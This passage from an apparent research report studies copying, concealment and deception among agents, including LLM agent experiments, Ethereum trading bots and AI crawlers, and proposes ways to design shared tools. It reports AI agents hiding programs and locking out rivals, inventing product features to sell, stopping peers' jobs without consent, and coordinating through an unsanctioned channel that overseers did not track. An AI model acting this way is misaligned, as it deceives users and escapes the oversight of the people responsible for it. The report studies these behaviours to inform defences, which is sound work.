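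The agents could also resolve the conflict openly. In 98% of Mythos 5 episodes they reached a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others or never settled. In many of the successful episodes, agents wrote messages explaining that their instructions conflicted, apologized for what they had done, removed their hidden programs and asked for a person to decide. They stopped hiding once they understood that their rivals had conflicting orders and weren't hostile. Mythos agents often locked the others out before making peace, so more capable models weren't always gentler.

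### Hiding a find from copiers

A direct test of the theory would let agents discover something, leave them worse off if others copied the discovery, and vary whether others could see it. None of these experiments did all three.

*Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (2025) gives the clearest case of hiding information from an observer, in a simulation without language models. An attacker plans a route to a goal using a simplified map that only it knows. A defender watches the attacker's moves, infers the map and places barriers in its way. The attacker's best plan is therefore to choose moves that make the map harder to infer. The attacker finds this plan by solving an optimization problem, so the result shows that concealment can help an agent, but not that an LLM agent would think of it.

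An LLM agent might also be bad at hiding information. *SNEAK* (2026) tests whether a model can hint at a secret word clearly enough for an ally who knows the word, but not so clearly that an eavesdropper can guess it. This is difficult for current models. An agent telling its partners about a discovery over a public channel would face the same problem, and might inform its rivals too. However, models in the test are instructed to keep a secret, so it measures their skill at hiding information and not their inclination to hide it.

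*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a simulated research community that comes closer to the right conditions. AI researchers work on about 1,500 open problems in private workspaces, and can share code and write papers together. They also compete to be first and to get credit, and the game ends when one of them reaches a target, such as a certain amount of credit for papers. A researcher that shares a promising result too early could help a rival win, and Anderson expects agents to obscure their work in that situation. The developers of K2-Horizon, a family of language models, built the community to produce data. If they train the models on that data, any habit of secrecy that helps a researcher win in the simulation could carry over to the models.

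## What has happened where software already watches and copies other software?

Trading programs on Ethereum have risked having their finds copied by other programs since at least 2017. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public record of transactions kept jointly by many computers. It also runs smart contracts, small programs that can hold and trade money. A trader normally sends a transaction to a public waiting area, the mempool, where anyone can read it until it joins the next block of the record a few seconds later. A program that finds a profitable trade therefore has to reveal it to rivals before the trade goes through.

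### Copying trades on Ethereum

Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019), in *Flash Boys 2.0*, studied bots that profit from price differences. On November 15, 2018, for example, someone offered to buy an obscure token at ten times its market price, apparently by mistake. A bot could buy the token and resell it to that person in a single transaction, bringing in about $267. Two bots competed for the trade by offering ever higher fees for priority, making a total of 85 bids in about 13 seconds. The winning bid came after five seconds and cost about $5. That bot's last bid, which came too late to count, would have cost it about $295, more than the trade was worth.

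Across 138,948 such trades, the winning bot kept a median of 65% of the revenue after fees. Most trades attracted no rival bids. The 65% only approximates a finder's share, because the bot that spots a trade first can lose it to another that sees its transaction and bids more.

In August 2017 the researchers published a report on these opportunities and tested their own bot, which succeeded 58% of the time. Other bots soon outcompeted it, and most of the profitable bots in the 2019 study had started shortly after the report came out.

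A bot can copy a trade without understanding it. It takes a pending transaction, replaces the sender's address with its own and offers a higher fee. An earlier simulation estimated that this method could have earned $35 million over 32 months. Traders responded by making their contracts check who was calling them, so that a copied transaction would fail.

Qin, Chaliasos and colleagues (2023), in *The Blockchain Imitation Game*, showed that this protection was weak. They built a program that copied both the trader's contract and the transaction and removed the check, in 0.07 seconds on average. Over a year of past transactions, it could have earned $149 million on Ethereum and $43 million on a similar network, BNB Smart Chain. These estimates are generous because they assume the copier can always get its transaction in first. About $74 million of the total came from imitating 35 known thefts.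 Qin and colleagues suggest that the operators who process transactions could use the same method to take the money before a thief does and return it to its owners.

The bots are fairly simple. *Frontrunner Jones and the Raiders of the Dark Forest* (2021) found that they don't rely on advanced software techniques and that example code is easy to find. People write the bots and decide when to change their tactics, so Ethereum can show how people and their programs respond when rivals can see a valuable find, but not whether an LLM agent would think of the same responses.

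### What the finder keeps

A theft in November 2026 shows that the first person to exploit a software flaw may keep little of the money. Someone found a flaw in sBOLD, an investment product run by K3 Capital, and began withdrawing other people's money. Copycats followed, and the product was almost empty within minutes, according to White's *K3 Capital's yield-bearing sBOLD vault drained in flash loan attack*. K3 Capital didn't suspend sBOLD until 40 minutes after the first transactions.

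Radar Digital's *Ethereum* gives figures from the analysis firm Bitquery. The thieves took $3.42 million in total. The original attacker got about $520,000, or 15%, while one copying bot withdrew $1.91 million.

The copiers didn't keep all of their takings either. The competing bots paid about $1.78 million for priority, more than three times what the original attacker received. The money went first to block builders, the companies that put transactions in order. K3 Capital says the builders passed nearly all of it to the recipients of fees for validators, the operators that propose blocks.

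In the flock model, scroungers split what the finder doesn't eat, whereas these bots had to outbid one another for it. When copying is fast and easy and only one copier can win, much of the find can go to whoever controls access to it, even though that party neither searched nor copied.

### Moving out of sight

Ordinary traders can also lose money when bots read their transactions. In a sandwich attack, a bot sees that someone is about to buy a token, buys some first, lets the victim's purchase push up the price and then sells.

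Suppose an automatic exchange holds 100 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 100,000 tokens, and sets prices to keep the product of the two amounts constant. A trader who spends 10 ether gets about 9,091 tokens. If a bot spends 10 ether first, it gets the 9,091 tokens and the trader gets only 7,576. The bot then sells its tokens for 11.8 ether, a profit of 1.8 before fees. Traders can limit such losses by setting the worst price they will accept.

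The bot in a sandwich attack eavesdrops on its victim rather than copying a discovery. But the victim has the same reason to hide as a finder that others copy, because being seen leaves it worse off.

Traders can hide transactions from bots by sending them privately and directly to block builders. *Frontrunner Jones and the Raiders of the Dark Forest* describes an early version of this, in which people gave a transaction to an operator called SparkPool. They had to trust SparkPool not to exploit the transaction itself.

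Most token trades on Ethereum are now sent through private channels. Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, found that the share visible in the mempool before execution fell from 60% in mid-2023 to less than 20% in mid-2026. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, quotes a similar estimate of 80% private use.

Showing that attacks caused the move is harder. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) followed 36,205 traders after their first sandwich attack in public view. Within 60 days, 37% had used a private channel for the first time. Among traders attacked seven times, the figure was 54%. But the study had no comparison group of traders who hadn't been attacked, and private use was growing anyway, from 32% of all transactions to 50% during the four months of the study.

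The traders' losses also don't fit a simple model in which traders hide whenever the expected loss exceeds the effort. Under that model, those who had lost more should have been more likely to switch, but losses were almost the same among those who switched and those who didn't. Many victims traded again on the same day, and Mancino and Rezzoli suggest that most may not have noticed the attack. If so, they couldn't have responded to their losses.

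### Does hiding work?

Mancino and Rezzoli confirmed 2,932 sandwich attacks on private trades in November and December 2024, and they conclude that private channels don't guarantee protection. But their counts suggest that private trades were much safer than public ones. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

| November–December 2024 | Public trades | Private trades |
|---|---|---|
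| Number of trades | 3.65 million | 8.77 million |
| Confirmed victims of sandwich attacks | 123,030 | 3,126 |
| Chance of being a victim | 1 in 30 | 1 in 2,800 |

Part of the difference may come from who uses each route, since professionals and bots that are hard to exploit probably make many of the private trades. The count of private victims is also strict. With the looser labels the researchers started from, the private risk rises to about 1 in 440, still about 17 times lower than the public risk on the same labels.

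Heimbach and colleagues studied a longer period, from July 2023 to June 2026. They found that only seven bots specialized in attacking private Ethereum trades. These bots made 30,607 sandwich attacks, compared with about 1.8 million by bots attacking public trades. When one of the seven stopped, another usually took over within a week, and similarities in their code suggest that they all belonged to one operator. Together they made about $255,000 after fees.

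Hiding trades also made the remaining attacks less precise. In attacks on public trades, the bot's first purchase usually came immediately before the victim's. In attacks on private trades, a median of 58 transactions separated the two, probably because the bot often had to guess when the victim's trade would go through. Other people's trades sometimes interfered, and 8% of attacks on private trades failed to make a profit even before fees, compared with about 1% of attacks on public trades.

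Results on other blockchains show that keeping trades out of a public mempool isn't enough to prevent sandwich attacks. Solana has no public mempool, but it shares transactions with several of the validators due to produce the next blocks. Heimbach and colleagues found 28 million sandwich attacks there, which earned the attackers about $345 million after fees. Monad, which has a similar design, had no persistent attackers, but it had been running for less than a year.

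On Base, another blockchain, some attackers didn't need to see pending trades because their victims' behavior was so predictable. A private channel can't protect a trader this predictable. Copies of an AI model that all make the same choice could have the same weakness, since a rival running the model could predict what they will do.

### Leaks from private channels

Many private channels deliberately show some information to outsiders. They auction bots the right to trade immediately after a customer, which can be profitable without making the customer's price worse, and they give the customer part of the proceeds. Using a private channel can therefore earn the customer money, but the customer has to trust both the channel and its bidders. About 63% of the victims in the attacks on private Ethereum trades appeared in the records of at least one such auction.

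Two of these services limit what bidders can learn. MEV-Share publishes hints about each transaction and a scrambled version of its identifying code. MEVBlocker removes sensitive details and mixes real transactions with decoys. Either method might work alone, but a bot can defeat the decoys by watching both services. It scrambles the codes from MEVBlocker in the same way and looks for matches on MEV-Share. A match shows the transaction is real, and the combined hints may reveal enough for an attack. Of the victims that Heimbach and colleagues could link to an auction, 28% appeared in both services.

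A third service, Blink, shows approved bidders the full transaction and trusts them not to exploit it. Blink appeared in the records of 62% of the linked victims. The bidders therefore had enough information to attack, but the information could also have leaked elsewhere, so the records don't prove that any of them did.

Private trades can also become visible by accident. A proposed block is sometimes left out of the permanent record, usually because it arrives late. By then other computers have received it and can read its private transactions, which go back to waiting for another block. Bots later attacked 2,875 of the 56,730 private trades exposed this way.

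Some of these trades also reappeared in the public mempool, while others were visible only to bots that had kept the discarded block. The table compares profits from the two kinds of attack, including only attacks for which the researchers could work out the fees.

| Where bots could see the trade | Attacks | Share of gross profit spent on fees | Median profit after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the discarded block | 592 | 11% | $37.31 |
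| Also in the public mempool | 586 | 76% | $0.01 |

Bots that watched for trades to attack profited mainly when few others watched the same place, which is a good example of frequency dependence. When a trade returned to the mempool, many bots could compete for it, and fees took almost all the profit from a typical attack. Far fewer bots checked discarded blocks, and five of them accounted for 82% of the victims visible only there.

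### Decoys and bait

Traders have also misled the bots that watch them. The best-known target is Jaredfromsubway, a bot that one report linked to about 70% of sandwich attacks on Ethereum between November 2024 and October 2025. In June 2026 an attacker tricked it into giving up about $7.5 million (Torpey, 2026, *Infamous Front-Running Crypto Bot 'Jaredfromsubway' Gets Tricked and Drained for $7.5M*).

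Over several weeks, the attacker set up 66 fake tokens, some imitating well-known ones, and exchanges that seemed to offer profitable trades. To make these trades, the bot had to let the attacker's contracts spend some of its money. At first each trade used up the permission immediately, so nothing seemed wrong. Later trades left part of it unused. Once enough unused permission had accumulated, the attacker used it to take the bot's real funds.

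Under the rule for when to believe a cue, an observer that could lose a lot to a false cue can tolerate very few of them. If the bot earned a hypothetical $10 from a typical real opportunity and could lose $7.5 million to a trap, it should have acted only if fewer than about one opportunity in 750,000 was a trap. A limit on how much each contract could spend would have let the bot tolerate far more traps.

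The attacker wanted the bot's money and wasn't protecting a find. Like a drongo giving a false alarm, the attacker needed its target to respond.

An earlier case of bait went to court in the United States. In April 2023 two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, made about $25 million in 12 seconds at the expense of trading bots. Prosecutors called it a bait-and-switch in which the brothers lured the bots into a trap by exploiting a bug in MEV-Boost, software that most Ethereum validators use. The charges included wire fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering. The trial ended in November 2025 without a verdict because the jury couldn't agree.

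On November 16, 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that she ruled the government hadn't proved that the brothers made any "material misrepresentations", which a wire fraud conviction requires. She described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use".

The ruling doesn't make bait legal in general, because Clarke considered only whether the evidence could support the charges, not whether the brothers had acted morally or committed some other crime. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes Clarke's observation that the transactions "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". A court could therefore judge bait differently in a shared environment whose users had agreed not to deceive one another.

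### Web pages and AI crawlers

On the web, publishers are the producers and AI companies are the copiers. The companies use crawlers, programs that fetch pages so that a model can learn from them or use them to answer questions. The text is non-rival because copying leaves the original in place, but the visits that pay for it are rival, since a person who gets the answer from a chatbot may never visit the page.

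Suppose a publisher spends $100 on an article and earns 10 cents from each visit. With 1,500 visits, it makes a $50 profit. If a chatbot answers 600 of those readers instead, the publisher loses $10 and has no reason to write the next article. The chatbot's users then lose too, much as scroungers do when too few birds search for food.

Publishers can't hide their work as completely as traders can, because they want people to find it. They can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away, but a crawler can ignore it. They can also require readers to log in, or block the crawlers they recognize, although blocking a search engine's crawler may reduce their traffic. AI agents that open pages for customers are even harder to deal with, because blocking one may lose the publisher a sale.

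Some websites also mislead crawlers. In March 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, introduced a tool that leads crawlers that ignore no-crawl instructions into a maze of machine-generated pages. Human visitors don't see the maze, so it doesn't mislead honest observers as false cues usually do. The tool works only while it can tell crawlers from people.

In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system that lets publishers charge for each page a crawler fetches. The right price depends on how many readers the copy replaces. In the example, each visit is worth 10 cents, so if one fetched copy served all 600 readers, the publisher would need to charge $60 for it to be as well off as before. A charge of 10 cents would make almost no difference.

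Companies decide in advance whether their crawlers search or copy, so the web is better evidence of how companies respond to copying than of how AI agents would.

### Copying a model's outputs

AI developers copy material from the web, but they are the producers when rivals copy their models. Rivals can do this through distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. A rival can then reproduce some of a model's abilities without repeating all the research behind them, so the original developer can lose its lead even though it still has its model.

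Unlike a bird that takes another's food, a rival that distills a developer's model often pays for the answers it uses. Whether the payment covers the developer's losses depends on how many answers the rival needs and how much business it later takes. The developer can't keep its answers secret because it sells them.

A developer can hide part of its model's output from copiers. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. Reasoning is valuable training material because it shows how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding it, but also user experience and the possibility of monitoring the model's reasoning, so the decision was only partly a response to copiers.

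Researchers have also proposed misleading copiers by altering a model's outputs so that they remain useful to readers but work badly as training data. If the changes made the answers worse, the main harm would be to honest customers. A developer would gain only if the protection was worth more than the business it lost.

Developers make these decisions, but their models may treat one another quite differently. For example, the OpenAI agents in the July 2026 incident pooled their solutions through a shared store instead of hiding them. Anderson treats this as unsanctioned cooperation.

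## How can shared tools and environments be designed to limit free-riding and deception?

Operators of shared repositories or message boards can set rules for every agent that uses them, whereas traders and publishers can mostly change only their own behavior. They can decide what agents see of one another, what an agent gains from making a discovery, who acts first, and what an agent loses by lying. Researchers have tested some of these measures on LLM agents, though mostly in games about contributions or scarce resources, where no agent had a discovery to copy.

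### How much agents see of one another

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) tested whether an operator can improve a group's results just by changing who observes whom. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, played six games of 20 rounds each. After every round, all ten got an anonymous summary of how the group had done. The researchers could add up to 90 links, each letting one agent see another's past choices. Agents couldn't send messages. The study covered 1,080 episodes, with 12 repetitions of each condition.

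In three of the games, an agent's own interests broadly matched the group's. Agents had to make their guesses add up to a hidden number, agree unanimously to hunt a stag, or discover that an unknown option had a higher payoff than a safe one. In the other three, they conflicted. Two were public-goods games, one of which returned nothing until contributions reached a threshold. In the third, agents chose whether to visit a bar that was enjoyable only if fewer than seven of the ten went.

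| Game | Interests of agent and group | Group score without links | Group score with all 90 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Broadly agree | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Guessing | Broadly agree | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Stag hunt | Broadly agree | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Public goods | Conflict | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Public goods with threshold | Conflict | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| Crowded bar | Conflict | 192 | 125 |

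Scores are comparable only within a row. The trend across numbers of links was statistically significant in every game except the stag hunt. It wasn't always smooth, as in the threshold game, where the score fell to 3,057 with 40 links and rose to 3,572 with 70 before dropping again.

Judging by the public-goods scores, agents contributed about 13 of their 20 tokens per round without links and about 6 when fully linked. In the bar game, fully linked agents did no better than if all ten had stayed home every night. Ilami and Heydari found that agents tended to imitate the peers they could see, except in the bar game, where they did the opposite. In the public-goods game, imitation mainly spread low contributions.

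The researchers also compared four ways of arranging 40 links between agents. In all three games with conflicting interests, agents scored worst when the links formed two tight clusters with a weak connection between them. Their scores were 13–33% lower than in the best arrangement, in which a few agents had many links. The agents in each cluster may have settled into their own bad habit, with too little outside influence to correct it. In the other three games, the arrangement made little or no difference.

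This is moderate evidence about one small model, in game settings the researchers chose so that information could make a difference. It is weaker evidence about scrounging, because an agent in the discovery game lost nothing when others used its discovery. The anonymous summary already gave every agent the best reward found so far, so the links revealed no secret.

Still, before making everything visible, an operator should ask which behavior that would spread. Restricting what agents see may also lead them to repeat one another's work. Milder measures, such as spacing out observations and requiring agents to search independently, had mixed results in Jha and colleagues' experiments.

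### What a finder gains

An operator can leave discoveries visible and make finding them more rewarding. The producer–scrounger formula shows what this does to the amount of searching. Suppose that each copier pays the finder a fraction t of what it takes from a find. This works exactly like raising the finder's share from a to a + t(F − a), so the proportion of agents that search becomes

[a + t(F − a)]/F + 1/G

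An exclusive period has the same effect if it lets the finder take the same extra amount before others arrive. If the operator instead gives the finder a bonus of b for each find, the proportion is (a + b)/(F + b) + 1/G. The table applies these formulas to the group of ten, with finds of 20 and an original finder's share of 4. The figures again come from simple arithmetic, not published results.

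| Measure | Agents searching | Total found in one round | Payoff per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 60 | 6 |
| Operator pays 4 for each find | 4.3 | 87 | 10.4, including 1.7 from the operator |
| Copiers pay a quarter of what they take | 5 | 100 | 10 |
| Finder takes 4 more before others arrive | 5 | 100 | 10 |

Payment from copiers leads to more searching than the bonus because it also makes copying less attractive.

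Exclusive periods work less well for discoveries that keep their value when shared. Suppose each find is a different bug fix, worth 1 per day for 20 days to any agent that uses it. As in the standard model, an agent either searches and uses its own fix or copies everyone else's. Copiers must wait four days.

Two of the ten agents will then search. Each searcher earns 20, while each copier earns 16 from each of the two fixes, or 32 in total. If the operator doubles the wait to eight days, two agents still search, but each copier earns only 24. The longer wait leaves the eight copiers worse off and produces no extra fixes.

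If the wait stays at four days and copiers pay finders a quarter of what they earn, four agents will search and earn 44 each, while the six copiers will keep 48 each after paying. Payment works so much better because a finder collects from every copier. An exclusive period makes more sense when agents compete and a discovery loses value as others use it.

While one agent has exclusive access to its find, others may waste effort looking for the same thing. An operator could reduce this waste by announcing each find immediately and releasing the details later, much like the honest discovery signal in Wolfe and Plotkin's model. But the operator would have to verify each find to prevent false claims.

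There is almost no direct evidence on delayed release among LLM agents. Ilami and Heydari compared showing agents more of their peers' choices early in a game with showing more of them late. No difference between the two schedules survived correction for multiple comparisons. Late information seemed to hurt in the bar game, but no agent had a discovery that a delay could protect.

### Giving credit and enforcing payment

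A finder can collect payment only if someone can tell who copied it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracing credit through chains of agents. If an agent answers a customer using a second agent's result, and that result relied on a third agent's work, all three would earn credit according to how useful their contributions were. This could encourage agents to specialize, but the paper doesn't test the proposal.

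Tracing copies is likely to be the hard part. If the system catches only half the copying, a payment of 25% works like one of 12.5%, and the proportion of searchers in the example falls from 50% to 40%. Skill registries would have to start recording who copied whom. Copiers could still rewrite a file to avoid paying, and finders could split one discovery into several to collect more. Charging for access, as in Cloudflare's payment per crawl, avoids tracing but makes agents pay before they know whether the material is useful.

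The evidence that payments change LLM agents' behavior is stronger than the evidence for any particular method of tracing credit. For example, small payments greatly raised the output of o3 agents that had withheld information from teammates.

Tewolde and colleagues also tested contracts among six models in four games. Each agent proposed payments that depended on the players' actions, and the agents then voted on the proposals. In their prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. A contract could make a lone defector pay the other player 2. The defector would then earn 1 instead of 3, so both players would do best by cooperating.

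With contracts, the agents achieved 80% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 7% without them. In a simulated population where models that earned more became more common, cooperation rose to almost 100%.

These results are fairly strong for simple games, but the experiment enforced every contract automatically and everyone could see what each player had done. A contract about copied code would need someone to judge whether copying had occurred. Contracts were also too complicated for some weaker models, which failed to coordinate in another game that more capable models handled well.

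### Who acts, and in what order

Agents that work for different people can also get in one another's way unintentionally. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single agent that served everyone, using 77 scenarios in four simulated environments and up to five recent models. The scenarios involve scarce resources rather than copied discoveries, but they offer the best evidence so far on rules for shared workspaces.

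In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers' agents shared a token budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four developers' agents had to get code fixes tested and merged before a deadline that left too little time for all of them. In the third, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic. The table shows how close each arrangement came to the best possible result or, for the clinic, how often it succeeded. Agents in the teams could communicate.

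| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for everyone | Opus 5, one agent per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for everyone | Sonnet 5, one agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code-release queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth environment, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honored the request about twice as often as a team did.

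Teams can do badly for reasons other than having different users. *CooperBench* (2026) reports that coding agents working together toward a shared goal did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload.

The most effective remedy depended on the problem. Under the token budget, many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16. The idle agents may have been leaving the work to others, but the study doesn't show that they expected anyone else to act. By contrast, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank peers' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, although episodes with such interference usually scored higher.

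Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader with no jobs of its own. Scores rose at every team size, and teams of four and eight did better than the single agent when the leader was told to rank jobs by value. Part of this advantage may come from the instructions, because the leader was told to put the budget where it would do the most good, while the single agent was asked to do its best for everyone.

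A leader could also make things worse. In the hardest code-release scenario, adding one without further guidance cut Opus 5's result from 65% to 38%. Teams did much better when all the agents knew the release manager's priorities and the leader began by dropping the least important fix. They averaged 97% across the three scenarios, though with only five runs of each. Opus 5 did about as well with the priorities alone, so clear priorities probably mattered more than the leader.

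In the clinic, better instructions alone raised success to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, higher than for single agents without them. The researchers told agents to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from relatives, and finish the booking before ending the call.

Agents placing group orders often paid before they had read their messages. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but it had the message in its context only about half to two-thirds of the time. The researchers reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its waiting messages. Opus 5 agents honored the request in 73% of reruns with the rule and 46% without it. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%. Letting only a leader check out made almost no difference.

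The checkout rule is attractive because it adds little overhead and doesn't depend on an agent's good intentions, but it doesn't stop agents from sending false messages. An AI judge found unsupported claims about people in more than half of the Claude teams' episodes in this environment. The researchers didn't validate the judge against human ratings, and their results don't show that the claims were deliberate or caused the failures.

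Similar rules could help a group of agents searching for discoveries. An operator could give each agent a different approach to try, or require it to check what others have found before starting. But fixed assignments can send agents to the wrong places. In Anthropic's search for software flaws, agents that were free to choose where to look made about half their finds outside the assigned code.

A leader also needs authority over agents that belong to different people, who may not accept the leader's priorities. Tewolde and colleagues tested a voluntary form of this authority, in which agents could hand their decision to a mediator whose rules everyone knew in advance. A mediator could, for example, cooperate only if every agent had delegated to it. Groups with mediators achieved 70% of the possible gain from cooperation.

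Operators will soon need to choose among such rules. Paliskara and colleagues point out that several people's agents can already add items to one DoorDash cart or work in the same Slack channel. They are releasing 74 of their scenarios as a benchmark, MAMUBench, which designers could use to test a rule before adopting it.

### Making lies expensive

A reputation system can make an agent lose future business when it lies. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested one in a simulated market where LLM agents wrote product listings. Under competitive pressure, different models invented product features in 63–80% of listings, despite instructions to be honest.

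The platform couldn't check the products and saw only customers' complaints, some of which were mistaken. A penalty proportional to complaints would therefore hurt honest sellers. If 5% of an honest seller's customers complained by mistake, each round's penalty equaled the complaint rate, and the seller regained a tenth of its lost reputation per round, its rating would settle at 2.5 stars out of 5.

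Yang and colleagues' penalty ignores complaints below a threshold and becomes harsher as a seller's reputation rises:

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the complaint rate, τ is the threshold, r is the seller's reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall strength of the penalty. The researchers included λ because they assume that buyers scrutinize trusted sellers less and so complain less often when misled. They set τ to 7.5% and λ to 3.6, so an honest seller with a 5% complaint rate loses nothing. A seller with a 17.5% rate is penalized for the 10 percentage points above the threshold, and the penalty is 4.6 times as large for a top-rated seller as for one with a reputation of 0.

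The penalty protected buyers by sending fewer of them to dishonest sellers. To change what the sellers wrote, the researchers also gave each seller a short note whenever its reputation fell, suggesting that it reconsider what might have reduced its sales. Sellers then invented far fewer features, but they kept inventing them when lying had no effect on their reputation. A control note with the same timing didn't explain the difference, so the sellers seem to have responded to the penalty.

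This is good evidence that a penalty can change LLM agents' behavior in a simulated market. But the note has to reach the agent, and an owner who profits from lies might remove it. The platform also sets its threshold by assuming that many sellers are nearly honest, which may be wrong in a market full of agents like these. In a shared repository, the complaints would come from agents that had tried a posted fix, and competitors could file false complaints.

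Simply showing agents one another's records has worked less well. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, groups achieved 32% of the possible gain from cooperation when agents could see a new partner's recent choices, but only 23% when they could also see the history of that partner's earlier partners. The models made poor use of this extra detail, which should have helped them tell justified retaliation from selfishness.

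An operator can also limit the harm a lie does. In the example above, the coding agent saves 30 minutes by following a true report and wastes 90 on a false one, so three-quarters of reports must be true for it to break even. An automatic test that cut the waste to 5 minutes would lower that share to one in seven. The operator would have to pay for the tests, and they would work only for claims that a program can check.

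### Identity and agent markets

Reputation is of little use if an agent can escape a bad one by starting again under a new name. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents lasting digital identities and signed credentials. For example, a marketplace could sign a record of an agent's completed sale, and a later customer could check the signature to confirm that the record came from the marketplace. The customer would still have to trust the marketplace to keep accurate records.

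They also suggest that agents bid for shared resources, such as computing time, with virtual money, and that each user get an equal budget. An agent in Anthropic's flooded job queue would then have gained nothing by sending extra requests. Equal budgets would also remove the advantage of running extra copies of an agent, as long as one person couldn't pose as several. Suggested safeguards against this include iris scans and networks of people who vouch for one another, both of which make users give up some privacy.

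In a market where agents bid, a more capable agent might get more for the same budget. People without agents would need some other way to take part. Tomašev and colleagues recommend trying such markets in small supervised pilots, but their paper offers no experiment showing that they reduce free-riding or deception.

### Hiding work from peers but not from people

Several of these measures limit what agents see of one another, but the people responsible for them still need to see what the agents are doing. The agents in the July 2026 incident coordinated through a channel that nobody meant to give them. Anderson notes that there is no evidence any of them tried to report or stop the others, so people can't count on agents to police their peers. Making everything public would help people monitor agents, but it would also give scroungers more to copy and could spread bad behavior.

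An operator could show agents only what they need from one another, while giving a complete record to the people responsible for the agents. For example, a coding agent's discovery could go into a private log for those people immediately and become visible to rival agents a week later.

Tomašev and colleagues describe most of the parts for such a system, although they propose them to prevent fraud and protect privacy. A tamper-proof log would record every agent's actions. AI overseers would monitor the log and flag problems, a second automated layer could freeze suspicious transactions, and people would review the hardest cases. To limit what peers learn, agents could use zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, a buyer could prove that it had enough money without revealing its budget.

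The idea is sound in principle, but a log records only the channels its designers know about, and the package cache in the July incident wasn't one of them. An operator would have to monitor every place where one agent can write something that another can read.

The log would also hold everyone's unpublished discoveries, so it would be valuable to copiers, and it could leak, as private trading channels on Ethereum did. The log's operators might have reasons to exploit it, especially if their company competes with the agents' owners.

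Privacy from peers can also weaken reputation. Tomašev and colleagues want zero-knowledge proofs to make it hard for observers to connect an agent's actions over time, but a reputation depends on connecting them. The overseers would need to keep a record linking each agent's actions and give peers only a summary, such as whether an agent's past reports were accurate. Peers would have to trust the summary, since they couldn't check the record themselves.

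Nobody appears to have tested this combination on LLM agents. It would be easiest to try inside one company, which already controls its agents' logs. In a public repository used by agents from competing companies, those companies would first have to agree on someone they all trust to see everything.
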